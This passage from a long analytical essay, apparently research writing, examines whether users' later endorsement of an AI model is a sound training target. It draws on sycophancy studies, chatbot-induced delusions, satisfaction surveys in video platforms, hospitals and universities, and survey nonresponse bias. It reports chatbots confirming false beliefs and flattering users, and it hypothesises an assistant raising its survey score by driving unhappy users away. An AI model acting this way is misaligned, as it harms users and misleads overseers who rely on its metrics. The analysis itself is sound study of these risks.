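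Some of the replies that counted as disempowering also look harmless. In one conversation, a father going through a divorce asked what to do that night about his daughter, who was crying with her homework unfinished. Both sample replies told him to go and sit with her and not to punish her for shouting. The one that counted as disempowering also told him to let the homework go, while the other reminded him that he knew her best and asked what felt truer to him. The preference model scored the disempowering reply higher, at 1.85 to 1.23, and a tired parent might well agree with that reply a month later. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that their grader sometimes judged replies with identical advice differently because only one included a phrase like "you know best".

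### Harms that users can and can't notice

The conversations with signs of actual distortion are the most relevant to an endorsement survey. In one group of about 50 conversations, users had sent partners, exes and relatives messages that Claude had drafted or coached them to write. Some recipients blocked the sender or escalated the conflict. Many senders regretted it immediately, saying that the words weren't really theirs or that they should have trusted their intuition. In another group of about 50, users had adopted conspiracy theories and other false beliefs that Claude had confirmed. Some had ended relationships or lost money as a result, yet most users in this group kept their false beliefs.

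(These descriptions are summaries written by a language model, and the quotations in them are not verbatim. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) warns that summaries from the same tool sometimes "assume the worst" and overstate safety problems.)

To regret relying on an assistant, a person has to see that something went wrong and connect it to the assistant. Both are usually easy when a message backfires, but a false belief can prevent them because it shapes how the person interprets what happens next. Suppose the project manager sends her brother a message the assistant wrote, and he stops answering her calls. By April she knows that sending it was a mistake. Now suppose instead that the assistant persuades her that her brother has always envied her. When he stops calling, she takes it as confirmation and is grateful for the warning. If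 the survey asks whether she regrets relying on the assistant, she will probably say yes in the first case and no in the second.

In the December sample, such a question would catch just over a quarter of the cases with signs of actual harm if it caught every distorted action and no distorted belief. This estimate is rough, and the true share could be higher or lower, because many people who regret a message never return to the conversation to say so, and many false beliefs leave no trace in the log.

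Selecting versions by their survey results could also favor harm that users don't notice. Suppose that in every 10,000 users, version A of an assistant leads 30 to send a message they regret and another 30 to adopt a harmful false belief, while version B leads 90 to adopt such a belief and none to send a message they regret. If those who regret a message answer no in April and everyone else answers yes, B gets 30 more favorable answers than A, although it harmed 90 people and A harmed 60. Williams and colleagues' booking assistant made a similar shift once a filter stopped it from lying.

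### When people do see through a false belief

Some people eventually recognize that a chatbot misled them. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) studied 391,562 messages from 19 people who said, or whose families said, that chatbot use had harmed them psychologically. Many of these people came from a support group. All the logs showed signs of delusional thinking, and more than 80% of the chatbots' messages showed signs of sycophancy. Messages that expressed romantic interest or friendship tended to precede much longer conversations, which would raise an engagement metric.

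This is good evidence that people can come to regret even an elaborate false belief. It can't show how often that happens, because people who still believe what the chatbot told them have little reason to join a support group or volunteer for a study of chatbot harm.

Users are probably more likely to notice that a belief is wrong if events test it. Noshin and colleagues quote a forum user whom ChatGPT's flattery had "deeply convinced" that a project would succeed. A project can fail in ways that are obvious to its owner, whereas a theory about a brother's motives may never be tested. Actions can also go wrong unnoticed, for example if a stiff, AI-written condolence note makes a friend a little more distant. Whether a harm involves a belief or an action therefore only roughly predicts whether a survey will detect it.

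### Failures without complaints

Ordinary mistakes often pass without comment too. In *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, Potts and Sudhof (2026) used a language model to look for failures in 100,000 ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024 that users had agreed to make public in exchange for free access. The model flagged some kind of failure in 63% of the conversations. In 79% of the failures, the user gave no overt sign of a problem. Sometimes the assistant confidently gave a wrong answer and the user accepted it. In other cases, it answered a question the user hadn't meant to ask, but the answer was plausible enough that neither side mentioned the mismatch.

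Users who don't complain about a failure may still have noticed it. The most common pattern was that the user stopped replying, and some presumably saw the mistake and gave up. A later survey could still reach them, which is an advantage over waiting for complaints. Many users also had little chance to complain in the chat, since 63% of the conversations had only one user message. Among longer conversations, the share of failures without any sign of a problem fell to 50%.

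Potts and Sudhof also had newer models answer 2,000 of the single-message requests. The models failed much less often, which is informative. Most of their failures were still invisible, but that was almost guaranteed because no users were there to react to the new answers.

### What transcripts leave out

None of these studies followed users after the chat to compare what they said there with how things turned out. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) shows where such follow-up would be most useful. An automatic grader found sycophancy in 9% of about 38,000 conversations from March and April 2026 in which people asked what they should do in their own lives. The rate was 25% for relationships and 38% for spirituality, where users may have few ways to find out that the assistant was wrong. Claude was also sycophantic in 18% of conversations when users pushed back,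 compared with 9% when they did not.

Anthropic used these patterns to write training scenarios about relationships, and had another copy of Claude grade the replies by the company's written principles rather than by whether users liked them. When tested on continuing real conversations in which earlier models had been sycophantic, the next model, Claude Opus 4.7, was sycophantic about relationships half as often as its predecessor. Anthropic can't say how much of the improvement came from the new training data, because much else changed between the two models.

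The company also says that transcripts can't show whether Claude changed anyone's mind or whom people would have asked instead, and it proposes interviewing people after they receive guidance. Interviews could reveal messages that users regret sending but never mentioned to Claude. They would be less useful for finding users' false beliefs about other people, since an interviewer who talks only to the user hears the same side of a quarrel that Claude did.

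## Satisfaction surveys as targets on platforms, in hospitals and in universities

Video platforms, hospitals and universities also have to rely on people's own accounts of their experience, and they have rewarded favorable ones for years. Platforms promote the kind of video that viewers rate highly. Medicare, the American public insurance program for older people, pays hospitals partly according to what patients say about their stay. Many American universities consider students' ratings in promotion and tenure decisions. Viewers mostly rate a video they have just watched, so their ratings reflect immediate approval. Patients and students judge a whole stay or course, which is closer to reported endorsement, but they often do so before the consequences are known.

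### YouTube's move to surveyed satisfaction

In its account of its recommendation system, YouTube says it learned in 2011 that clicks were a poor guide to what people wanted. Someone looking for Wimbledon highlights might click on several videos of fans talking in their bedrooms before finding any tennis. The company added watch time to the system's signals in 2012, and views immediately fell by 20%. But watch time also includes videos that people stay up late watching and later regret. YouTube therefore began asking some viewers to rate a video from one to five stars, and it counts time as "valued watchtime" only if the viewer gives the video four or five.

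Most viewers never rate most videos, so YouTube trained a model to predict the ratings they would have given. YouTube keeps some real ratings out of training to check the predictions. Arab News reported that the aim was to prevent the bad feeling that follows hours of uninspired viewing. It also reported that the change raised concerns about trapping people in bubbles of misinformation.

YouTube acknowledges that a satisfied viewer can be misinformed, for example by videos claiming that the Earth is flat. Trained evaluators therefore judge the accuracy of news and science videos, and YouTube uses a model to extend their judgments to the rest of the site. These accuracy ratings can override the satisfaction score. After YouTube began demoting videos that came close to breaking its rules in 2019, the time Americans spent watching such videos through recommendations, rather than subscriptions,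 fell by 70%.

That is good evidence that the demotion worked, but YouTube's account doesn't isolate the satisfaction survey's effect. Mozilla, a nonprofit that campaigns on internet policy, argues that the company still puts engagement ahead of well-being. A YouTube director says in PPC Land's *Subscribers skip 90% of uploads in their feed, YouTube director says* that no single metric is a good indicator of value.

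### What surveys added to clicks

Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues (2024), in *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking*, collected evidence from a workshop with staff from seven platforms and from published and leaked documents. Five of the seven platforms used surveys about individual posts or videos. Such surveys can clarify why a user engaged with a post. For example, someone who likes a photo of a celebrity at an awards show may care about the awards, the artist or the dress. Platforms also usually survey a random sample of users, whereas a small share of users produces most of the likes and comments.

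Facebook asked people whether posts were "worth your time". In a 15-day test in 2020, it used predicted answers to help rank political posts, and views of misinformation fell by 12%. The drop is encouraging because the survey didn't ask about misinformation. But several workshop participants said that people rarely choose anything below four on a five-point scale, and that "worth your time" is a low standard. YouTube once tried to spread out the answers by offering options from "not good" to "absolutely outstanding".

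Facebook also asked users whether posts were "good for the world". Former employees say the company chose this question because the answers correlated with its other measures of misinformation. That may be a sensible way to choose a question, but a company could also use it to find one that makes its product look good.

Survey answers are hard to predict. One platform reported a typical correlation of about 0.2 between predicted and actual answers, so its predictions explained about 4% of the variation.

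A question about the whole product has a different weakness, because the answers barely change when the product does. After Facebook changed its feed in 2018 to favor what it called meaningful social interactions, the number of people reporting the highest level of satisfaction rose by 0.5%. A survey of 100,000 people found no difference in general well-being between those who had the new feed and a group that had gone six months without it.

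Suppose half of users would give the top answer and a new version raises that share by 0.5%, from 50% to 50.25%. A company would need about 630,000 answers for each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the change. If 2% of people respond, it would have to ask more than 31 million people per version. The April question is also about a whole product, so a company could struggle to distinguish similar versions of an assistant. But differences between assistants could be larger than differences between feeds, since a new version can change everything the user reads.

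Short tests can also show the opposite of the long-term effect. When Facebook removed filters against clickbait and other low-quality posts for a random group of users, they were slightly more active after a month but less active after two years.

### Two recommenders trained on the answers

Cunningham and colleagues knew of no clear public evidence that ranking by survey answers helped retention. Two later company accounts provide some evidence about live products. Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes a survey question shown to people while they watch short videos: "To what extent does this video match your interests?" Meta trained a model on the answers and added its predictions to the ranking system, which modestly boosts videos with high scores and demotes those with low scores. Of the videos the model identified as matching someone's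 interests, 63.2% did, compared with 48.3% under the previous rules.

Christakopoulou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping for User Satisfaction*, made predicted satisfaction part of the training reward itself, on a large platform they don't name. The survey asked about an item from the user's recent history, and about 2% of people responded. The reward was

reward = engagement × predicted probability that the user was satisfied

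The reward was zero if the predicted probability of satisfaction was below 0.75. For example, if engagement is measured in minutes and simply multiplied by that probability, a 20-minute video with a 70% chance of satisfying someone scores 14, while a 10-minute video with a 90% chance scores 9. The recommender would therefore learn to favor the long video. With the cutoff, the long video's reward is zero. In live tests, both versions reduced unsatisfying engagement, but only the version with the cutoff significantly increased satisfying engagement.

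| Live result | Unnamed platform | Facebook Reels |
|---|---|---|
| High survey ratings | +0.48% | +5.4% |
| Low survey ratings | −1.89% | −6.84% |
| Other reactions | Likes +0.53%, dislikes −1.11% | Total engagement +5.2% |
| Content that breaks platform rules | Not reported | −0.34% |

In both cases the ratings improved and no other measure the companies reported got worse. This is reasonable evidence that survey answers can be a better target than clicks when they are only part of what a system optimizes. But most of the other measures also track approval or engagement. Neither company reports whether viewers were better off, and a recommender could raise its ratings by changing people's tastes, as in the simulations by Carroll and colleagues.

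Christakopoulou and colleagues measured success with a different model from the one that supplied the reward, but both models predicted viewers' ratings.

Researchers are now applying similar methods to text written by AI. *From User Behaviors to Satisfaction Judgments* (2026) trains a model to predict people's satisfaction with AI-written summaries of search results from their behavior and explicit ratings. *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (2026) warns that it is hard to keep a system aligned with scarce survey answers when behavioral data are much more plentiful.

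### Paying hospitals for satisfied patients

American hospitals survey patients after they go home, using a standard questionnaire called HCAHPS that asks about their stay, including how well staff managed their pain. The Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, began publishing hospitals' pain scores in 2008. In 2012 it began using the survey in a program that adjusts hospitals' payments based on quality (CMS, 2017). By fiscal year 2014 the survey accounted for 30% of a hospital's total score in that program, according to slides by the health researcher Ron Hays (2016).

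Critics feared that doctors would prescribe opioids to earn better scores on the survey's pain questions. The American Hospital Association (2016) objected to the wording of the questions. One asked whether the patient had needed medicine for pain, which might imply that medicine was the best or only treatment. Another asked how often staff "did everything they could" to help with pain. A hospital can score well on that question by doing more, even when that isn't good for the patient.

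In a separate notice, AHA (2016) said that the survey should still ask about pain, that the scores should stay public, and that redesigned questions should eventually count toward payment again. CMS (2016) removed the pain questions from the payment formula starting with fiscal year 2018, although it said there was "no empirical evidence" that they affected prescribing. It replaced them with questions about how staff talked about pain, then removed those too in its rule for 2019. The episode suggests that a plausible worry can be enough to end an incentive. It is weaker evidence that survey scores cause overtreatment, although it is often cited as a case of that.

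### Do satisfied patients do worse?

*The Cost of Satisfaction* (Fenton, Jerant and colleagues, 2012) is the best-known warning about patient satisfaction. The study used a national survey in which 51,946 adults rated their care from 0 to 10 and reported how often their doctors had listened, explained things clearly, shown respect and spent enough time with them over the past year. It compared the most satisfied quarter of patients with the least satisfied quarter, adjusting for health, income, insurance and earlier use of care.

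| Outcome | Most satisfied compared with least satisfied |
|---|---|
| Odds of an emergency visit, following year | 8% lower (borderline significance) |
| Odds of a hospital admission, following year | 12% higher |
| Total health spending, following year | 8.8% higher |
| Spending on prescription drugs, following year | 9.1% higher |
| Risk of death, average follow-up of 3.9 years | 26% higher |

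One explanation is that doctors please patients by agreeing to tests and treatments they ask for but don't need. Unnecessary treatment can do harm. Fenton and colleagues also cite research finding that doctors whose pay depended more on satisfaction were more likely to provide optional services, such as advanced scans for new back pain.

Patients' satisfaction could instead be a sign of illness, because people who depend heavily on their doctors may be more grateful to them. Fenton and colleagues doubt this, since the satisfied patients reported better health and excluding the sickest people increased the difference in mortality to 44%. Friedberg, Safran and Schneider (2012) suggested in *Satisfied to Death* that flaws in the method might explain the results. Hays points out that better care could have prevented only 21% of the deaths, that more than half of the deaths occurred over two years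 after the relevant survey, and that more than half of the most satisfied patients reported worse experiences a year later. The point about preventable deaths is weaker if the concern is unnecessary treatment, which could cause deaths that better care for the original illness would not have prevented.

Other research finds that satisfaction is associated with good care. *Primer on adult patient satisfaction in perioperative settings* describes a study in which major surgery cost Medicare $2,698 less over 30 days at hospitals with higher satisfaction scores, mainly because patients needed less care afterward and fewer returned to the hospital. *Elements of patient satisfaction* also cites evidence linking satisfaction to fewer readmissions. *Association Between Crowdsourced Health Care Facility Ratings and Mortality in US Counties* reports higher death rates in counties where health facilities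 had lower online ratings, though such counties can differ in many other ways.

*Patient-Reported Outcomes and Total Health Care Expenditure in Prediction of Patient Satisfaction* found that, among 10,157 adults, those who were healthier were more satisfied, as were those whose care cost more. A hospital rewarded for satisfaction could therefore improve its score by making patients healthier or by treating them more.

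None of this shows what happened when Medicare began paying for satisfaction. Fenton and colleagues' data end in 2007, five years before those payments started. *Mortality Risk and Patient Experience* notes that national scores had improved only modestly over three years and that hospitals had a limited understanding of how to raise them. That is some reason to think the incentive was too weak, or the scores too hard to raise, for much gaming to occur.

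### Well-rated professors and later courses

Universities usually can't tell whether a popular professor teaches well, because students choose their own courses and professors set different exams. The United States Air Force Academy largely avoids both problems by randomly assigning students to professors in required courses and having all professors of a course use the same syllabus and exams. *Does Professor Quality Matter?* (Carrell and West, 2010) used records of 10,534 students to compare how calculus professors affected results in introductory calculus and in later required courses that built on it, such as aeronautics.

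Professors whose students did well in calculus tended to get higher ratings, but their students did worse in later courses. Professors rated one point higher on how much students had learned tended to have an effect on calculus performance 0.59 standard deviations above average, and an effect on later performance 0.47 below. The professor whose students did worst in later courses had the sixth-best ratings. Lenient grading can't explain this, because the professors graded calculus exams jointly, each marking one question for all students.

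Professors saw the exam in advance, so some may have prepared students for it at the expense of deeper understanding. Carrell and West offer other explanations, including that students who got a poor calculus grade may have worked harder later to make up for it. In that case, the low-rated professor deserves less credit for their progress.

The evidence that good ratings predict *worse* learning is weaker than it looks. Carrell and West report a correlation of −0.68 between professors' rankings in the two kinds of course, but that figure uses smoothed estimates for individual professors. Their direct estimates of the variances and covariance imply a correlation of only about −0.15, statistically indistinguishable from zero. The effects on students were also small, with a professor one standard deviation better than average raising students' results by about 5% of a standard deviation. According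 to Carrell and West, an earlier version of the study, which covered more subjects, concluded only that ratings were poor predictors of later achievement. It is safer to conclude that ratings provide little information about lasting learning.

Nobody asked the students to rate their calculus professors again after the later courses. Some might have changed their minds, and a second set of ratings would have been much closer to reported endorsement.

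### How an assistant compares

| Setting | Who could influence the respondent | What a good answer earned | Outcome outside the survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video platforms | The recommender, by choosing what people watched | Promotion of similar videos | Little, apart from evaluators' judgments of accuracy |
| Hospitals | Staff, during the stay | A higher score in Medicare's payment program | Deaths, readmissions and prescriptions |
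| Universities | The professor, throughout the course | A better chance of promotion or tenure | Exam results in later courses |
| An assistant trained on reported endorsement | The assistant, possibly until the day of the survey | A training reward | Rarely any for personal advice |

The comparison with doctors holds best where people ask for something that may not be good for them. A patient who wants a scan is like a user who wants to hear that her brother is to blame for a quarrel, because agreeing is the easiest way to please either of them. Fenton and colleagues note that doctors can refuse a request and still satisfy the patient if they address the worry behind it, although this takes longer. An assistant isn't short of time, so it could do this more easily than a doctor.

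The professors' case resembles that of advice whose benefits come late. A calculus student may mistake good exam results for a sound understanding of the subject, just as the project manager may mistake a well-written report for progress in learning to write one. The academy could check its students' progress because they all took the same later courses, but there is no comparable shared test for people who receive personal advice.

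The recommenders most resemble an assistant in how they learn, since both can use predicted answers to adjust their behavior across millions of users. But an assistant can also defend its advice to the user, even weeks later. A recommender can't explain to a viewer why its videos were worth watching, and a nurse can't explain the care they gave once the patient has gone home.

Hospitals and universities also search for higher scores much more slowly than AI training does. A nurse may learn that patients like a certain phrase, but she can't test thousands of phrases and adopt the ones that work. She has professional duties and a conscience that may stop her from flattering a patient, whereas an assistant's restraint depends largely on what else its developer trained it to do. The modest changes in hospital scores are therefore weak evidence that training an assistant on users' endorsement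 would be equally harmless.

An assistant's developer can often check a record of what the assistant told the user before she answered the survey. Hospitals rarely have a transcript of what a doctor said at the bedside, and CMS had to decide what to do about the pain questions in its patient survey without such transcripts.

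## Survey data: who answers, who drops out and who has left

Hospitals, universities and video platforms hear only from people who answer their surveys, and so would an AI company. The project manager could be missing from the April results because she saw the question and closed it, which is *nonresponse*. She could also have stopped using the assistant in mid-March, so a question inside the app never reached her. This is *attrition*, the loss of people between the start of a period and measurement. *Survivorship bias* is the error of treating those who remain as representative of everyone who started.

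Missing people do no harm to the average if they feel the same as everyone else. Let *Y* be 1 for a user who is glad she relied on the assistant and 0 for one who isn't. Let ρ be the probability that a user ends up answering, which includes the chance that she is still there to ask. In a large group,

bias of the respondents' mean = Cov(ρ, *Y*) / mean of ρ

A low response rate doesn't create bias by itself, but it increases the bias from any given covariance between users' likelihood of responding and the endorsement they would report. Surveying ten times as many people at the same response rate shrinks the margin of error without reducing the bias, so the company becomes more confident in an equally biased estimate.

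### From 60% to 90% without helping anyone

Suppose 1,000 people start using an assistant in March, of whom 600 are glad they did and 400 are not.

| | Glad | Not glad | Share glad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone who started | 600 | 400 | 60% |
| Still using it in April | 600 | 200 | 75% |
| Answered the survey | 180 | 20 | 90% |

If all 1,000 users answered at the same rate, the score would be about 60%. If half the unhappy users leave first, it rises to 75%. If 30% of the glad users and 10% of the remaining unhappy users then answer, it rises to 90%, although nobody is better off. The formula gives the same result. A glad user has a 0.3 chance of answering, and an unhappy user has a 0.05 chance, because half have left and a tenth of the rest answer. The mean of ρ is 0.2, the covariance is 0.6 × 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.06, and the bias is 0.06/0.2 = 0.3, or 30 percentage points.

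The company can see only that 1,000 people started, 200 answered and 180 said yes. The true share could be anywhere from 18%, if the 800 missing people were all unhappy, to 98%, if they were all glad. The usual margin of error for 200 answers is about 4 points, but it covers only chance variation in sampling. With a million users, the margin would shrink to about a tenth of a point, but it would still be centered on about 90%.

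### Why optimization makes this worse

*Scalable Online Survey Framework* (2019) points out that the users available to answer change over time, and that nonresponse makes surveys hard to compare. A company could still compare one month with the next if the bias stayed constant, but it can shift as the respondents change. Choosing versions of the assistant by their survey score then favors those that raise the score by changing which users are missing.

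If 600 of 1,000 users are happy with an assistant, winning over 150 of the unhappy ones would raise the share of happy users from 60% to 75%. Losing 200 of the unhappy users would raise it by the same amount, and may be easier. An assistant could drive them away just by being curt with users who seem hard to please. The assistants that Williams and colleagues trained learned to treat people differently based on cues as slight as a favorite color.

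Randomly assigning users to versions doesn't solve this. *User Sentiment as a Success Metric* (2019), a paper from Google, warns that naive comparisons of optional survey responses can be biased even in fully randomized A/B tests. Randomization makes the users assigned to each version alike, but those who respond may still differ. Suppose 60% of users are satisfied with either version. If version A keeps everyone and version B drives away half its unhappy users, B's satisfaction rate will be 75% and A's will be 60%, even if every remaining user answers.

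The score also rises if more of the satisfied users answer. If 60% of the satisfied users in the example replied instead of 30%, the score would rise from 90% to 95%. An assistant could cause this by asking people to respond just after a success, or by being so friendly that users who are attached to it feel they ought to reply.

These effects can build on each other. *Recommender Systems as Control Systems* (2026) simulates a platform with 1,000 users in two nearly equal groups, one with a 50% chance of receiving a recommendation and the other with 40%. Users who got no recommendations left, so the better-served group came to dominate, and the people who remained influenced who joined. *Group Retention when Using Machine Learning in Sequential Decision Making* (2019) models a similar loop in which people leave a system that makes too many mistakes about them. *Retention Induced Biases in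 a Recommendation System with Heterogeneous Users* (2024) therefore judges a system by its steady state, when new users offset departures. All three papers rely on models, so they show that such loops are possible but not how strong they are.

Lost users also mean lost revenue, which should give a company some protection. It would presumably notice if a fifth of its customers left within a month, though it might not if new customers were arriving faster than that.

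### What a reward model makes of silence

A reward model trained on the answers in the example would learn from 20 dissatisfied users but none of the 200 who left. It would then score replies to all users, including people like those who left.

The developer has to decide how to treat missing answers. If silent users are dropped from the data, the assistant is penalized little for driving people away. Counting silence as disapproval causes a different problem, as Meta's work on heart reactions shows. Han and colleagues labeled every reply without a heart as a 0, although very few replies get one. Hearts clustered in emotional bonding with the chatbot, recommendations and personal writing. The reward model also learned to give some valid refusals low scores, because people rarely react warmly to a refusal. Filtering such examples out of the training data barely helped, so the team relied on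 a separate safety reward to compensate.

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*, address the same ambiguity in signals such as copying a reply. People often copy a good answer to a factual question, but they seldom copy anything from an open-ended conversation, even one they enjoyed. The researchers assume that a user copies a reply only if she likes it and is inclined to act on it, neither of which is observed directly. When a reply isn't copied, their model estimates the probability that the user disliked it and the probability that she liked it but didn't act. The researchers prove that the method is unbiased if those probabilities are correct. It is unclear whether they would be correct for real users, because the experiments simulated who gave feedback.

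Users heart or copy a response right away. A yes in an April survey comes later, so it also depends on whether the user still uses the assistant.

### Who leaves ratings

Very few people rate an assistant unprompted. In *Reading Between the Lines*, Nam, Salawa and Chandra (2025) studied 372 developers using a coding assistant inside Google for nine weeks. The developers gave a thumbs-up or thumbs-down on 0.6% of turns, and in only 2% of conversations. The researchers also used a language model to judge the tone of what the developers typed. Developers who didn't return during the last four weeks had been more negative in the preceding four. The correlation was weak, at 0.15, but it is some evidence that people who leave are less happy than people who stay. The study included only developers who had made more than ten requests, so it excluded anyone who gave up after the first few.

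In the worked example, satisfied users are more likely to answer. With one-click ratings, the opposite can be true. *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* (Morandi and Viswanathan, 2026) mentions a deployed system whose ratings implied a quality of 34%, compared with an estimated 83% after correction. On Claude.ai, by contrast, about four-fifths of the rated conversations in Sharma and colleagues' study had a thumbs-up. We can't tell from either figure which way an endorsement survey would be biased. Angry former customers might be more likely than contented ones to answer an emailed questionnaire, which would make the score too low.

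The direction can also change over time. Sharma and colleagues list a change in who gives feedback as one possible reason disempowerment potential became more common in rated conversations.

### Ratings that rise by themselves

A high response rate doesn't guarantee candid answers. *Reputation Inflation* (Filippas, Horton and Golden, 2020) studied a large online labor market where 81.8% of employers rated the workers they had hired. The share of five-star ratings still climbed from 33% to 85% in six years. Some of that increase reflected better work. To find out how much, the researchers trained a model on early reviews to predict the stars from the written comment, then applied it to later ones. The comments had become more positive, but the stars had risen much faster, and the researchers attribute more than half of the increase to inflation. Employers who called the work "terrible" gave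 1.4 stars on average in 2008 and 2.4 in 2015.

For ten months the platform also collected private ratings that neither workers nor future employers could see. These fell slightly while the public ratings of the same jobs rose. Of the employers who said privately that they would definitely not hire the worker again, 28.4% publicly gave four stars or more. The platform then began publishing averages of the private ratings, in batches so that workers couldn't tell who had given which. The private ratings immediately began to rise, while the written comments changed little. Since workers couldn't retaliate against a particular employer, the most likely explanation is that employers didn't want to hurt workers' prospects.

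Employers rated a whole job within 14 days of its end, which makes these ratings closer to reported endorsement than a thumbs-up is. Users who believe that answering no could get a favorite assistant changed or withdrawn would have a similar motive to be generous, and the petitions over GPT-4o suggest that some people care that much. Filippas and colleagues argue that inflation is worse where ratings are personal than where people rate products or restaurants, but it is hard to say where an assistant falls between the two.

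### Enthusiasts who refuse to go without

METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, ran into the opposite problem in an experiment it began in August 2025 with 57 open-source developers (METR 2026). The developers listed tasks they planned to work on, and METR decided at random whether they could use AI for each one. More and more developers declined to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably contributed. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they were holding back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One developer finished none of the tasks assigned to be done without it.

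METR concluded that its estimate of how much AI speeds up work was unreliable and probably too low, because the tasks and people expected to gain the most were missing. (Expecting to gain is not the same as gaining, so even the direction of the error isn't certain.)

A trial of an assistant's real benefit has to compare users with people who do without it. The users most attached to the assistant are the least willing to do without it, and they may also be the most likely to answer a survey about it. A survey could therefore overrepresent the people a trial leaves out. If the survey found high endorsement and the trial found little benefit, the gap might come from manipulated endorsement, but it might also arise because the two methods reached different people.

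METR is considering shorter, more intensive experiments with higher pay. It could also assign each developer to work entirely with or entirely without AI. That would deal with the withheld tasks, but more developers would probably refuse to join.

### Reaching the missing people

The simplest fix is to choose the sample before anyone has left. A company could pick 1,000 new users on the first of March and report on all of them, including those who later leave. It would need a way to contact them outside the app and their permission to do so. In the example, emailing the 200 who left and getting answers from 10% of them would add 20 unhappy replies, lowering the score from 90% to 82%. That is still far above 60%, because glad users remain three times as likely to answer.

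Trying harder to get everyone to respond may not close the gap. The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, caution that extraordinary efforts to reach reluctant people can make some estimates more biased. This could happen if reminders mostly prompted satisfied users who hadn't got around to replying. A 2010 study of two national household surveys suggested that pressing people to respond can also lower the quality of their answers.

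A more promising approach is to follow up intensively with a small random sample of the people who didn't answer. In the example, 420 of the 800 missing people are glad and 380 are not. If the company picks 80 of them at random and pays enough that all 80 reply, it should hear from about 42 glad users and 38 unhappy ones. Multiplying the 42 by ten and adding the 180 glad users who answered originally gives 600 out of 1,000, or 60%. This estimate has a margin of error of roughly 9 points, but it is centered on the right number, unlike an estimate from 200,000 volunteers.

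This works only if nearly all 80 people answer. If only 60 do, the missing 20 represent 200 of the original 1,000 people, so the true share is uncertain by 20 percentage points before any sampling error. The payment must also not make people's answers more favorable to the product, which a company could check by randomly varying the amount.

Nobody appears to have tried this with an endorsement survey of AI users. The closest evidence on paying respondents is only mildly discouraging. In early 2026, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers about how much AI added to their work. It paid about 70% of participants an average of $200 each, but about 2% of the people it emailed responded. Its own staff and their contacts responded far more often, and the staff reported smaller gains than any other subgroup. METR suspects this is because its staff knew about its earlier findings that people overestimate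 what AI does for them. Whatever the reason, the overall figure from such a survey depends on the mix of people who answer.

### When weighting works and when it fails

Weighting takes less work because it uses only the answers already collected. Suppose half of an assistant's users are daily users and half are occasional users. If 80% of the daily users and 40% of the occasional users are glad, the true share is 60%. But if 30% of daily users and 10% of occasional users answer the survey, the raw score is 70%. Weighting the two groups equally, to match their shares of all users, brings the score back to 60%.

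Now suppose that users' opinions affect whether they answer. In both groups, happy users answer at 30% and unhappy ones at 10%. The raw score is 82%, and weighting lowers it only to 79%, because happy users are overrepresented within each group too. Statisticians call data *missing at random* if, among people with the same known characteristics, the chance of answering doesn't depend on the answer. In *Testing Bias of Mean Estimates Due to Not Missing at Random Nonresponse*, written at the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, Sverchkov notes that most adjustments rely on this assumption and that it often fails.

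Morandi and Viswanathan simulated how wrong estimates of user satisfaction can be when users rate only some AI answers. They used about 10,000 answers that GPT-4 had scored and treated 62.5% as satisfactory. Response rates varied by topic. Unhappy users were more likely to respond, by a factor that also varied by topic, up to a set maximum. The table shows each estimate's error in percentage points.

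| Maximum factor | Raw average | Weighted by topic | With assumed response rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5 | 0.2 | 12.5 |
| 3 | 18.0 | 11.8 | 4.4 |
| 10 | 36.3 | 24.6 | 7.7 |
| 30 | 43.0 | 31.2 | 12.9 |

When only the topic affected who responded, weighting was almost exact. When opinion also affected who responded, weighting removed only about a third of the error. For each topic, the survey data contain two numbers, how many people responded and how many were positive, but there are three unknowns: the true share of satisfied users and the response rates of the satisfied and the dissatisfied. Similarly, the 200 answers in the worked example are equally consistent with 60% of users being satisfied, with response rates of 30% among the satisfied and 5% among the dissatisfied, and with 90% being satisfied, with a response rate of 20% in both groups.

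The last column shows the results of a model that assumes about 7% of satisfied users respond and dissatisfied users are about 2.5 times as likely to. It did much better, except when opinion had no effect on who responded. But 7% is also the average response rate built into the simulation, so the test favored the model. Morandi and Viswanathan suggest that operators can read such figures off a dashboard, but a dashboard doesn't count the unhappy users who stayed silent. And if satisfied users are in fact more likely to respond than dissatisfied ones, the model adjusts the score in the wrong direction. Applied to the 180 favorable and 20 unfavorable answers, it would raise the score from 90% to 96%.

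### Worst-case bounds

A company can avoid guessing how the missing users would have answered by reporting the full range of possible results, which is 18% to 98% in the example. The width of the range always equals the share of the original group that didn't answer, so it is 80 points here and would be about 18 points at the labor market's response rate. Calculating the range requires no assumptions about why people didn't answer. It does require taking the answers at face value, so it can't show whether the assistant talked some users into being glad.

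Such bounds are usually too wide to choose between two versions. Suppose one version pleases 60% of its users and another 70%, and those who answer happen to be typical. The bounds would prove the second version better only if more than about 91% of each group answered. Adding an assumption narrows the bounds but can make them wrong. If the company assumes that glad users were at least as likely to answer as unhappy ones, but no more than three times as likely, the range shrinks to between 75% and 90%. This excludes the true 60%, because glad users were six times as likely to answer once users who left are counted.

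The lower bound could also serve as the score, which would treat every missing person as unhappy. An assistant would then gain nothing by driving dissatisfied users away, but it would still gain by coaxing satisfied ones to reply. It would also lose credit for users who left because they no longer needed it, such as the project manager if it taught her in March to write her own reports and she then closed her account.

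## Telling real benefit from manipulated endorsement

A change in the project manager's standards does not prove that the assistant manipulated her. Her standards would change if it talked her into being easily pleased, but also if it taught her to write better reports. Carroll and colleagues point out that people change without anyone manipulating them, and that many of these changes are good.

When a user's standards for work reports change as she uses an assistant, there is a rough way to tell whether she has really learned something. Her new standard should help her predict which reports her boss will send back, and she should apply it as strictly to the assistant's drafts as to her own. If she is lenient only toward the assistant, she has probably learned something else. Changes in how she makes personal decisions are harder to judge because no boss reviews those decisions. For example,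 in March she might have been embarrassed to let software settle her private life, but by June she says she is glad to let it make decisions about her brother.

### When endorsement counts
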